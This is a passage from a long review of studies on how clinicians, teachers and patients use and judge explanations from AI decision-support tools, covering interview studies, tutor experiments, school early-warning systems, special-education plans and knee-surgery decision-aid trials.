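Clinicians describe wanting to know several things before they rely on a colleague or a computer. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with seven intensive care doctors and nurses at a hospital in Bristol, England. They liked to double-check their decisions with colleagues, who might point out an abnormal blood test or a drug the patient had been given. The doctors and nurses also relied on how a patient looked from the end of the bed, which is hard to capture in a record.

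The Bristol clinicians said that when a patient leaves intensive care, the receiving ward gets a spoken summary, but the outreach team that may later check on the patient does not. If a doctor mentions only in that summary that an AI prompted a decision, the outreach team will not hear it. The interviews did not include consultants, the most senior doctors, who usually have the final say.

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, and showed them three ways of documenting a model. The clinicians most wanted to know which patients the model had been trained on data from, so they could judge whether it applied to their own patient. One asked whether a model trained only on people with an early stage of spread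 to the lymph nodes would still suit someone at the next stage.

Mingels and colleagues cite the misuse of a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment. Doctors used it to help choose the initial treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. They would not necessarily have noticed the mistake from a list of the factors behind each prediction, because the model could have been working as intended. A plain statement of whom the tool was for might have alerted them, and it is short enough to repeat to a colleague.

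The Dutch clinicians also wanted more useful measures of accuracy. Developers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be a bad choice if it misses too many cases, or raises too many false alarms, for the decision at hand. The clinicians disagreed about whether software should refuse to make predictions for patients outside its scope. One who wanted to keep the option of getting predictions for such patients noted that some people in their sixties are frailer than others over 70.

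People in different jobs may want different amounts of detail. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed mock-up screens to four doctors and four nurses at a German university hospital. The planned system will recommend ventilator settings. Its first screen shows a level of certainty and warns about unusual input values. A second screen gives more detail, including which inputs were available and how much each one mattered.

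Both groups liked the first screen. On the second, the doctors chose the most detailed list of inputs, with each value and when it was measured, while the nurses chose a simple list of which inputs were available or missing. For the invented sepsis patient, seeing the time of measurement could have prompted someone to connect the blood sample with the seizure. Like these nurses, Penda's clinicians mostly preferred brevity.

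The preferences are weak evidence of a difference between the professions because all four doctors had helped to develop the system, while the nurses were new to it. The doctors also rejected a third kind of explanation, a simple "if-then" rule, because they feared it would oversimplify the model and mislead people who were not experts. Jung and colleagues then did not show the rule to the nurses, so their study provides no evidence on whether the nurses would have liked it or been misled by it.

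Everyone could read the chart of how much each input mattered, but one doctor asked what consequences to draw from it, and the nurses doubted that they would use it in daily work. These responses are a useful warning for designers, but they were based on mock-ups with invented data. The Norwegian developers learned little from asking their clinicians in the abstract, and the useful request came only when Hanne disagreed with a prediction about a real child.

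How researchers recruited participants also matters. Jung and colleagues invited doctors from their own project, and Rahman and colleagues started with people who had worked with them before. Mingels and colleagues approached 26 clinicians, but 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. All these studies probably miss the busiest clinicians, who may have the least patience for explanations.

### Five sentences or ten

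A larger experiment tested whether some of the information that clinicians ask for changes their opinion of a tool. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, sent a written case to American family doctors and internists and received 420 responses. The patient is a 33-year-old woman with symptoms that could indicate either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The doctor receives advice from a fictional AI tool called MedAssist and must decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer her for a specialist ADHD assessment.

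Some doctors read a five-sentence description of how the hospital used the tool and which records it drew on. Others read a ten-sentence version that also covered where the developers had trained it, on what data, and its AUC. Doctors who read the longer version were 0.14 points more confident in the decision on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The longer version also made no significant difference to how much doctors thought the tool had improved the patient's care.

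The additional sentences covered much of what the Dutch clinicians had requested, but the experiment does not establish that people ask for information they don't use. Information about training data should make a doctor more confident when the patient resembles the people in the data and less confident when the patient does not, and these effects could cancel out in an average. A doctor can also use the information well without feeling more confident. And the AUC was the measure the Dutch clinicians had found hard to apply.

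Doctors who had used AI before, or knew it well, were more likely to say that MedAssist had improved their confidence and the patient's care. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend more training in AI, but they did not assign experience at random, and doctors who already like AI may seek out that experience. The responses date from 2023 and early 2024, when only 19% of the participants had used AI in clinical practice. Only 420 of the 10,000 doctors sampled replied, and they may also be unusually interested in the subject.

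The type of decision seemed to matter more than the length of the description. Doctors deciding on a prescription trusted the tool less and relied more on their own examination than those deciding on a referral. The differences were about a fifth of a point and came from exploratory comparisons. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the greater risk of prescribing a drug, though the two cases also involved different illnesses. A referral also means that another professional will examine the patient before treatment starts.

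## Studies of teachers and school decisions

A teacher who is unsure how to grade an essay has no specialist to refer it to and, outside formal examinations, no standard way to get a second opinion. One teacher usually marks the work, comments on it and is responsible for the result. But the teacher may have known the pupil for years, and can often reverse a poor decision within weeks. Few doctors in the studies above had either advantage.

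There is much less evidence on AI explanations in education than in medicine. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 user studies of explanations in healthcare. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found 52 strong causal papers on generative AI in education, but only 12 examined tools for educators. The findings on those tools concern time, the quality of feedback and the effects on pupils, not whether an AI's reasons help a teacher judge its advice.

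### An experiment with tutors

The closest equivalent to the medical experiments is *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge whether tutors' messages to a student who had just solved a maths problem were effective praise. Effective praise credits the student's effort in specific terms instead of just saying "good job". Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the right answers.

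After a short lesson on praise, everyone judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with a written reason, the verdict with the relevant words highlighted, and the verdict with both. The researchers chose the messages so that the AI judged 16 of every 20 correctly. Each cell gives the figure for tutors, then for lay people.

| Shown with the message | Correct overall | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
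|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% |
| Verdict only | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% |
| Verdict and reason | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% |
| Verdict and highlights | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% |
| Verdict, reason and highlights | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% |

People did slightly better with AI than without it, but no group's average accuracy reached the AI's 80%. Written reasons increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, as they did for lay people in the skin experiment. Highlights had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. With a written reason, tutors made 5 fewer errors per 100 messages than with the verdict alone when the AI was right, and 9 more when it was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written reasons would reduce tutors' total errors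 only if the AI was right more than about 64% of the time (9 ÷ 14).

Lay people did better than tutors overall, mainly because they followed the AI more. The difference in accuracy was significant in the two conditions with highlights, but not with a written reason alone. Chen and colleagues describe this as experts overruling good advice. Without AI, however, the tutors were no better than the lay people, so their training had apparently given them no advantage at this task. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about teachers who are better than lay people at judging such work.

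In a result the paper doesn't discuss, the row without AI shows that tutors were wrong about half of the messages that the AI misjudged, but only a quarter of the others. Tutors and the AI evidently found the same messages hard. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.23 between their errors, lower than the 0.5 used as an illustration earlier. When a tutor and the AI independently agreed, they would have been wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors had been unrelated.

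Participants also took longer to read messages with explanations, spending about 10 to 13 seconds on them compared with 6 or 7 seconds on messages with only a verdict. The extra time matters to a teacher with a lot of marking.

### Marks, comments and trust

Earlier research focused on whether teachers trust AI. In 2022, Nazaretsky, Cukurova and Alexandron published an instrument for measuring teachers' trust in educational AI. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), which cites their work, examined how teachers judge explainable AI for course design in a study with 26 participants. Trust scores can indicate whether teachers are likely to accept a tool, but they don't measure whether teachers accept the right advice from it.

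*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested whether trust in an explanation depends on who gives it. Participants read explanations of predictions about students' success in a course, attributed either to human teaching assistants or to models. They trusted the assistants more even when the reasoning was identical. When two models gave increasingly different explanations, trust in them fell, but the same differences between two assistants did not reduce trust. Perhaps people see disagreement as normal between colleagues but as a fault between models. Participants were also sometimes willing to act on a model's reasoning without trusting the model, so a trust rating does not reliably predict what a teacher will do.

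That experiment concerned predictions, while the evidence on marking comes mostly from classrooms, without a comparison that isolates the effect of explanations. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary pupils questioned AI scores when friendly comments came with a low grade. Teachers stepped in to explain the feedback, and some rewrote the comments in their own voice. The mismatch gave pupils a good reason to question the mark. A teacher who edits the comment to fit the mark before the pupil sees it, without checking the mark, hides that reason from the pupil.

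Teachers generally say they check the AI's output. One engineering teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compared the software to a new teaching assistant, useful for fast first comments, but said, "I still review and make final grading decisions." The glaucoma experiment with optometrists showed, however, that having the final say does not guarantee a careful review. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 45% of surveyed American teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used AI grading tools during the school year, but only 17% had received training that covered how to check AI output such as grades. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* warns that heavy use of AI for marking may erode teachers' own skills, which would further weaken their checking.

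AI could instead provide the second opinion that schools lack. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares an instructor's marks with an AI's to find inconsistencies, without assuming that either is right. This is a sensible use because teachers can be biased by a student's race or gender, and knowing the student for a long time may either strengthen or correct a bias. But *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A difference between the two marks may therefore result from the wording of the prompt, and the teacher would have to reread the essay to find out. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, the teacher would mark first and ask a colleague only about the essays where the AI disagreed.

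Students seem to want a person involved when a grade counts. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), which had groups of 44 and 53 students, some accepted an automatic grader for practice but wanted a human to check real grades. Staff on their course already did this for exams, which may have given them the idea. The teachers in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) wanted the power to override AI decisions, but worried that pupils would think the AI was fairer than the teachers. The pupils said they trusted human teachers more. EU law treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk.

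The effects of AI on feedback are better established than its effects on marks. Walker and colleagues report that educators with AI-generated drafts or suggestions gave more and better feedback without spending longer. But in one study, giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their pupils' motivation and confidence, and a general teaching chatbot lowered achievement among pupils of weaker teachers. The review suggests that teachers may need more expertise to judge and adapt advice from a general tool.

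### One pupil flagged at risk

Early warning systems use records such as attendance and marks to predict which pupils may fail or drop out. These systems are older than chatbots, and a 2016 report cited in *DMP_AI* (Yang et al., 2024) found them in just over half of American public high schools.

In an invented example, the software puts 15-year-old Maya's risk of failing the year at 40%, compared with an average of 15% at her school. Her absences add 12 percentage points, missing homework adds 8 and falling maths marks add 5. Her form teacher has known her for two years and is surprised, because she works hard in class. He emails the school counsellor: "Maya's been flagged, mostly attendance."

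The counsellor has never met Maya. She asks an LLM to draft a letter home, and the draft includes a warning that Maya's "poor attendance is putting her at serious risk of failing" and a proposal for an attendance contract. Maya's father telephones, annoyed. Since an operation, Maya has had physiotherapy every Tuesday morning, when her class has maths. The school office recorded the appointments as ordinary absences. She missed the lessons, could not do the homework and fell behind, so the three bars on the screen all have the same cause.

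Maya could well fail maths, as predicted, but her father's information changes the remedy. She needs catch-up lessons or a different appointment time, and an attendance contract would be useless. Help for a struggling pupil depends on the cause, unlike the treatment for sepsis at Duke, so reasons matter more here. The three bars could not show the cause, but they could show the school which records to ask about. The counsellor would have done better to send the dates of the absences and ask what caused them.

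The mistake is easy to correct if the family speaks up. The school can arrange the lessons and see within a month whether the homework starts coming in again. A family that is less confident, or doesn't read the school's language easily, might sign the contract without objecting. The note about poor attendance could then affect how Maya's next teacher sees her.

Ignoring such software altogether would also have a downside. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers wanted an AI about as good as people at predicting whether students would drop out. People in the laboratory were right in just under 70% of cases, while simple models exceeded 95%, so the researchers had trouble making one that was inaccurate enough. The participants had never met the students, and a teacher would know more, but the result is a reason not to assume that knowing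 students personally predicts dropout better than their records do.

No study described here observed a teacher, a counsellor and a parent discussing a warning, or a team of teachers discussing a dashboard (a screen that summarises data about pupils). Researchers have mostly asked teachers individually what they would like. In *ClassInSight* (2024), teachers looked at data on who had spoken in their lessons. One wanted to study such data with a group of colleagues. She also wanted it at staff meetings, because she doubted that the principal realised "he talks 95% of the time". Another teacher thought the data would help when supervising staff.

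Teachers may not welcome such data when it contradicts them. In design sessions with 13 teachers for *Learning Analytics Made in France* (2019), one concern was that teachers might take an indicator that contradicted their judgment as a criticism of their ability to assess pupils. The concern is reasonable, because Houston's schools used software scores to evaluate teachers. Teachers who expect a dashboard to be used against them have little reason to bring it to a meeting.

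The two teachers who tried *LearnLens* (2025) trusted summaries based on their pupils' answers but were wary of the software's recommendations for what to teach next. This distinction is sensible because they could compare a summary with the lesson they remembered. In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026), six instructors gave high ratings to another dashboard, which summarised students' conversations with AI without showing them in full, to protect privacy. One instructor still wanted to inspect the details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much to share. Maya's case supports both requests, because her dates of absence would have helped the counsellor, but she should decide whether to disclose her medical history.

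### Asking a chatbot instead of a mentor

Many teachers now use AI, although estimates vary with the question asked. Gallup surveyed 2,232 American public school teachers in spring 2025 and found that 32% used AI at least weekly for one or more of nine tasks. Laird and colleagues asked about any use in class during the year and found that 85% had used it. These figures do not show whom teachers would have asked if they had not used AI.

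*What K–12 Educators Are Actually Prompting to AI* (Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 150,000 prompts that 4,400 teachers sent to one company's chatbots in October 2024. In just over half of the prompts, teachers asked the chatbot to make something, such as a lesson plan or a quiz. In another 31% they asked for information or advice, most often about lesson content, and in 15% they only expressed a thought or feeling. One teacher wrote of "feeling a little upset about her response", which sounds like something to tell a colleague. But teachers' reflections on their own practice, which are central to conversations with a mentor, were not among the five most common kinds of prompt.

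This evidence suggests that chatbots mainly replace searching and drafting. However, the data cover only one month on one platform, and a new teacher who asks a chatbot how to explain an exam format could once have asked a colleague instead.

Interviews suggest that teachers sometimes turn to AI when no colleague is available. For *Relief or displacement?* (2025), Dangol, Bowers and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers in one large American district. One valued AI as a "thought partner" because "teachers are really isolated, even though we work with people constantly". The teachers also talked about AI with colleagues and introduced one another to the tools, and one enthusiast ran a training session for his school. Such conversation often takes the place of official advice. In a 2026 Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Teachers aren’t getting formal guidance on AI, poll finds* (2026), only 18%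 of teachers had received formal guidance on using AI, while nearly half had received informal guidance, for instance by talking to someone. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, teachers in higher-needs schools were less likely to receive guidance.

Some districts offer a chatbot alongside mentors. Education Week (2025) reports that Albuquerque's chatbot for new teachers and their mentors was used nearly 5,000 times in its first months, though its creator insists it cannot replace a real mentor. *TeachingCoach* (2026) describes a chatbot for instructors with a dashboard where they can also book a consultation with a human expert. Teaching experts rated its conversations above GPT-4o's, but the evaluation did not test whether the chatbot changed how many consultations instructors booked. Counting the bookings would be easy and would answer a question that the surveys leave open.

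Teachers, like doctors, have a motive to keep quiet about using AI. In Laird and colleagues' survey, half of parents and 49% of students agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. One teacher told Dangol and colleagues that some parents would be "very upset" to learn about such use.

### Education plans written with parents

An individualized education program (IEP) is an American legal document that sets goals for a pupil with a disability and lists the services the school will provide. Educators and families maintain it together, as Michigan Public explains, so it is a clear case of shared decision-making in schools. It also takes hours of paperwork, and 45 states reported shortages of special education teachers in 2024–25.

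Laird and colleagues found that 57% of special education teachers had used AI for these plans, or for similar plans under another disability law, in 2024–25. That was up from 39% a year earlier, though the wording of the question had changed. About 28% used AI to choose accommodations, such as extra time in tests, which is a decision about the child rather than a writing task. Fifteen percent used it to write a whole plan, up from 8%.

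The evidence that AI improves the plans comes mainly from scores for how well teachers write goals. A randomised trial by Rakap and Balikci, cited in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), found that AI helped teachers write goals for autistic preschool children faster, and that the goals scored higher on a standard checklist. A specific, measurable and well-phrased goal can score well on such a checklist but still be wrong for the child. A literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) concludes that AI may improve goals written by less experienced teachers, while experienced teachers often do as well without it. The review also warns that plans may become less individual.

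One teacher interviewed by Dangol and colleagues uses Gemini to prepare reports for IEP meetings. She enters a pupil's test scores, without the name, and asks what strengths and weaknesses they show. Gemini might reply that the reading scores show a certain trend. Leaving out the name protects the pupil's privacy, but Gemini interprets the scores without information about whether the pupil was ill on the day of the test or is still learning English. The parents may take the resulting interpretation as the judgement of a teacher who knows their child.

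Parents have known the child longest, so they are well placed to correct such an interpretation, but they are less likely to challenge it if they think it rests on the teacher's own knowledge of the child. In Laird and colleagues' survey, nearly two-thirds of parents whose children had such plans thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in this work, so telling parents about it need not cause conflict. K-12 Dive reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, which ran the survey, advises schools to discuss the use of AI with parents and pupils. None of these studies tests whether parents question more of the plan, or improve it, when they know AI was used.

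Ordinary school reports have the same problem. The Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* (2026) describes a 2026 British survey in which 55% of primary teachers who used AI used it for report writing. A parent reading a fluent paragraph about a child's progress cannot tell which observations the teacher made and which the software added.

Schools can revise a plan, but sometimes they do so too late. NASET's journal describes a Utah case, *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, in which a school team decided over the parents' objections that an autistic boy entering sixth grade no longer qualified for an IEP. He declined further, and the team did not reverse its decision until the following May. AI had no reported part in the school's decision, but the parents' lawyer cited court rulings that an AI had invented, and in 2026 a judge ordered the lawyer to pay the district $7,000.

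## Studies of explanations shared with patients

A patient can correct an AI's mistake only if someone passes on its advice in a form the patient can use. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026), shared decision-making requires the clinician and patient to recognise that there is a decision to make, compare the reasonable options, discuss the consequences that matter and agree on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences.

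A patient with a badly worn knee, for example, can have the joint replaced or manage with exercise, weight loss and painkillers. When the surgeon explains these options, software can estimate the patient's chance of having less pain after surgery. As they discuss what matters to the patient, an LLM can reword the risks or ask about priorities. It can then recommend an option and later record why the surgeon and patient chose it. The estimate needs only factual support, but a recommendation to operate also depends on how much pain relief is worth to a patient who would have to take weeks off work.

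### Rankings that assume a goal

McDougall (2019) made this point in *Computer knows best?* about IBM's Watson for Oncology, the system that the Korean researchers compared with a tumour board. Watson sorted treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. McDougall objected that ranking treatments this way presupposes that the patient's goal is to live as long as possible. Some people with terminal cancer would rather be comfortable. Doctor and patient may also not notice that the ranking depends on a choice of goal, because the list looks like a medical finding. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* discusses this problem as "machine paternalism", in which the programmers' values replace the patient's.

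Which treatment is better can depend on the goal, as an invented example shows. Treatment A gives a patient 24 months to live on average, eight of them with severe side effects. Treatment B gives 20 months with hardly any. If a month with severe side effects is worth w ordinary months to this patient, A is worth 16 + 8w ordinary months and B is worth 20. A is therefore better only if w is above 0.5, whereas ranking by survival is equivalent to setting w to 1 for every patient.

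McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which takes in the patient's goals before it ranks the options. In the example, the software would ask the patient for w. But few people could answer before discussing what the side effects are like, and a busy clinic might skip the question and leave the default in place. It would be more useful for the software to show that the ranking changes at w = 0.5, so that the doctor and patient can discuss whether the patient's w is above or below that.

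*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits a debate about Watson between McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. McDougall argues that a patient's values should drive the ranking of treatments, because discussing them in reaction to a finished list makes them secondary. This is her answer to the objection that Watson only gave advice and left the doctor free to bring in the patient's wishes afterwards. The experiments with professionals support her on this point, since people's decisions tended to move towards whatever the AI recommended. A heading such as "ranked by expected survival" would be an easy partial fix, because it faithfully explains the order and almost any patient could use it to object.

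Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, are more concerned with opacity than with fixed goals. They argue that "black-box medicine" works against decisions based on shared information and deliberation, because doctors cannot meaningfully understand how the system reached its output. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, thinks that rigorously validating the model can partly meet this need for understanding. This is probably true for the patient's part of the decision, since a patient can weigh pain against recovery time without knowing how a model computed the odds, provided the odds are reliable. But validation does not help when the model is built around the wrong goal, because a model can predict survival perfectly and still rank the treatments in an order the patient would reject.

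### Two trials with knee patients

A patient decision aid is material that explains the options and helps patients work out their preferences, usually before an appointment. The best-known trial of an aid that uses AI, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned patients with advanced knee arthritis at a clinic in Austin, Texas, to two groups and analysed results for 129 of them. Everyone received educational material. The intervention group also answered questions about their preferences, such as how much surgical risk they would accept, and received a report with their personal chances of benefit and complications after a knee replacement.

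The patient and the surgeon received the report at the same time, and the surgeon went through the figures during the consultation. Because both had the same page in front of them, this avoided the loss of information that occurred when the sepsis alarm passed from the screen to the family by telephone.

Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues repeated the trial at the same institution with 201 patients (*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, 2025). Each cell gives the result with the full aid, then with education alone.

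| Measure | 2021 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process (out of 100) | 69 / 49 | 84 / 71 |
| Gave less than the top score for shared decision-making | 12% / 47% | 32% / 41% (could be due to chance) |
| Length of consultation in minutes | 27 / 25 (could be due to chance) | 24 / 23 (could be due to chance) |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% / 12% (could be due to chance) | 25% / 15% (could be due to chance) |
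| Knee score at last follow-up (out of 100) | 51 / 43 | 70 / 47 |

The decision process improved in both trials, and this is the most believable result. The questionnaire used to measure it covers whether the surgeon offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked about preferences. But the aid contained questions about preferences and a page of pros and cons to discuss, so a better score partly shows that patients received the aid. On the broader measure of shared decision-making, which rates how much effort the clinician made to explain and listen, the aid had a clear advantage in the 2021 trial, but the difference in the 2025 trial was smaller and could be due to chance.

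The knee scores in the 2025 trial are harder to believe. The groups were about equal at three months. By six to nine months, patients who had used the aid scored 22.5 points higher, although three-quarters of them had not had the operation. Their surgery rate was ten percentage points higher than the other group's, so even if every extra operation had added 50 points, the group's average would have risen by only 5. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plans, but that would be a surprisingly large effect for a report read before one appointment. The two surgeons co-wrote the paper and knew which patients had the aid, so they may have treated the groups differently.

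The report also couldn't predict how a patient would do with exercise and painkillers instead of surgery, because its model was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement. Patients need both predictions, since a 70% chance of improvement with surgery is a weaker reason to operate if the chance without it is, say, 60%. The report gave no reasons for its probabilities, and neither trial separated the effect of the AI's predictions from that of the questions about preferences.

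Other researchers have found it hard to repeat such benefits. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two trials by Bansback and co-workers of an online aid for knee patients that included an individual report for the surgeon. In the first trial, the aid improved the quality of decisions, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. In the second, it had no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life, perhaps because people in a busy surgical clinic had too little time to use it.

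### "Your most likely choice"

*Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial in men aged 50 or over who were deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. The test can find cancer early, but it can also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. All 367 men in the analysis watched a video, received counselling and ranked their priorities. About half then saw a message that began "Your most likely choice is" and named either accepting the test or reconsidering it. Because this recommendation was the only addition to the decision aid, the trial is a cleaner test of its effect than one that changes several things at once.

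The model had learned from 507 earlier participants to predict what a man would choose, using his priorities and facts such as his age, education and marital status. Staff presented the result as a "second opinion" based on the choices of similar patients. It did not meet Kempt and Nagel's definition of a second opinion, because the model had not assessed whether the test would benefit him. The model is value-flexible in McDougall's sense, since it takes the patient's priorities as input. But a man might also get the message to accept the test partly because other married men with his level of education had accepted it.

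Men who saw the message felt less conflicted about the decision (by 0.44 standard deviations) and more satisfied with it. They were also more likely to say they had received adequate advice, which is expected because the message gave them more advice. The trial did not test whether the men's choices suited them, so it does not show whether feeling surer was a benefit.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the message strongly influenced what men did, but their figures don't establish this. Of the 67 men told that they would probably accept, 51% accepted, compared with 18% of the 118 told that they probably wouldn't and 24% of the men who saw no message. If the model worked at all, however, the men it predicted would accept were already more inclined to do so. Overall, 30% of the men who saw a message accepted, and the difference from 24% could be due to chance. The researchers could have measured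 influence by also running the model for the comparison group without showing them the predictions, then comparing men with the same prediction across the two groups.

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a systematic review of 39 publications on AI in planning care with patients. The review could not estimate an overall effect because it combined trials with protocols, interviews and theory. A second review covered 26 studies of what users think of AI decision aids. Patients often found the aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, bias, and too much or too little treatment. Both groups may be right, since a patient can tell whether a page is clear but can seldom notice that it leaves out a risk factor. In the skin experiment, the explanations that read best misled lay people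 the most.

### A stroke patient on paper

Most of these aids produce a fixed report. *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) proposes a framework in which an LLM would rewrite its explanation as the conversation goes on. The paper distinguishes methods such as SHAP, which address how a system produced its output, from what it calls "AI reasoning", which would tell the patient why the output matters in their own case.

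Their example is hypothetical. An 82-year-old has a stroke caused by a blocked artery in the brain, and scans show that much of the threatened tissue could still recover. Doctors could remove the clot through a tube passed into the artery, or treat the patient with drugs alone. The patient has high blood pressure, mild cognitive impairment and a history of small strokes. The framework has four phases:

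1. The clinician enters the examination and scan results, the patient and family say what they want (to stay independent, for instance), and software collects the patient's history and the treatment guidelines.
2. Predictive models estimate the results of each treatment. Removing the clot might raise the chance of living independently from 25% to 50%, with a 10% chance of a serious bleed in the brain. The clinician sees a table of outcomes at 90 days, and the patient sees pictures and plain language.
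3. The patient asks about recovery, the LLM revises its explanation, and the clinician checks the old and new versions side by side.
4. The patient chooses to have the clot removed, and the AI drafts a record of the reasons.

As'ad and colleagues made up the whole example, including the patient's choice, and used no working system. The second phase shows what a useful explanation might contain. It gives figures for both treatments, which the knee report did not, so a family can weigh 25 more independent survivors in every 100 patients against ten serious bleeds. However, the figures are trial averages, and an 82-year-old who has had earlier strokes may well do worse.

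The third phase is riskier. As'ad and colleagues want the LLM to adapt to what patients say, for instance by giving more prominence to non-surgical treatments when someone is worried about surgery. This could address the patient's concern, or it could tell them what they hope to hear. Showing both versions to the clinician is a sensible precaution if there is time to read them, which is doubtful during a stroke. The framework also requires the LLM to cite guidelines or studies for what it tells the patient, which helps with checking the medical claims. But its explanation of why an option suits this patient could still be plausible without being faithful to the underlying models.

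### What patients need to hear

Patients probably need less than this. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) begins with a radiologist whose software gives a spot on a lung scan an 87% probability of being cancer. The patient asks why the software gave that result, but the radiologist has only the number and a heat map, and neither explains it. European law gives patients some grounds to ask for an explanation, but does not specify what a good one would contain.

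Ankolekar proposes telling patients four things: what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its important limits, and the alternatives. For the lung patient, the radiologist might say that about 87 in 100 spots with this score turn out to be cancer, so the next step is to take a sample. She could add that the software is less reliable in people with scarred lungs, if that is true, and that a repeat scan in a few weeks is another option. She can explain all of this within a minute, without the heat map.

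According to Ankolekar, patients who get too much technical information tend to defer to the doctor instead of engaging with it, and between 22% and 58% of EU citizens already have trouble finding, understanding and using health information. She judges an explanation by whether the patient can afterwards say what the system recommended, how certain the recommendation was and what else they could do. This is a better standard than whether patients liked the explanation, and the decision aid trials could have used it.

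A survey experiment from two Michigan universities tested what else people look for. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that in December 2024, 3,000 American adults each judged 12 imaginary visits involving AI diagnosis, choosing the one they preferred from each pair. Describing the AI as equal to or better than a specialist raised the chance that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5%, and having a clinician present raised it by 18.4%. Government approval, certification and representative training data also made people more likely to choose a visit.

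The effect of accuracy depends on how inaccurate the worst AI in the survey was, so those two figures do not show that people would give up the clinician for a better AI. The survey did not vary whether anyone explained the advice, and people may want a clinician there for comfort, to catch errors or to answer questions. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warned that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to oversee AI during a visit. In that case, their presence would reassure patients more than it should.

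### Explanations that patients bring with them

Patients also arrive with explanations they got from chatbots. Shaw Local's *Patients turning to AI chatbots for medical advice, risking dangerous missteps* (2026) cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* reports that 19% use chatbots to interpret test results.

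Jeffries (2026) reports in *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* that the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are adapting to patients who come with diagnoses and questions from AI. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report* describes a survey of 211 American providers by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices. In the survey, 38% said that patients regularly brought summaries written by ChatGPT, and 37% said that patients had made serious health decisions on its advice before seeing them. Nearly two-thirds thought this use increased the risk of misinformation. These percentages are shares of providers, so they don't show how many patients use ChatGPT in these ways.

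Individual accounts conflict on how chatbot explanations affect appointments. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, has a chatbot translate his test results into plain English. He says in KIOS's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) that his oncologist no longer has to explain his scans, and that appointments have become "much more of an action-planning session". Robert Wachter told Scientific American that better-informed questions are generally healthy, but that he sometimes spends the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what a chatbot advised. Patients of Jason Goldman, a Florida internist quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol drugs.

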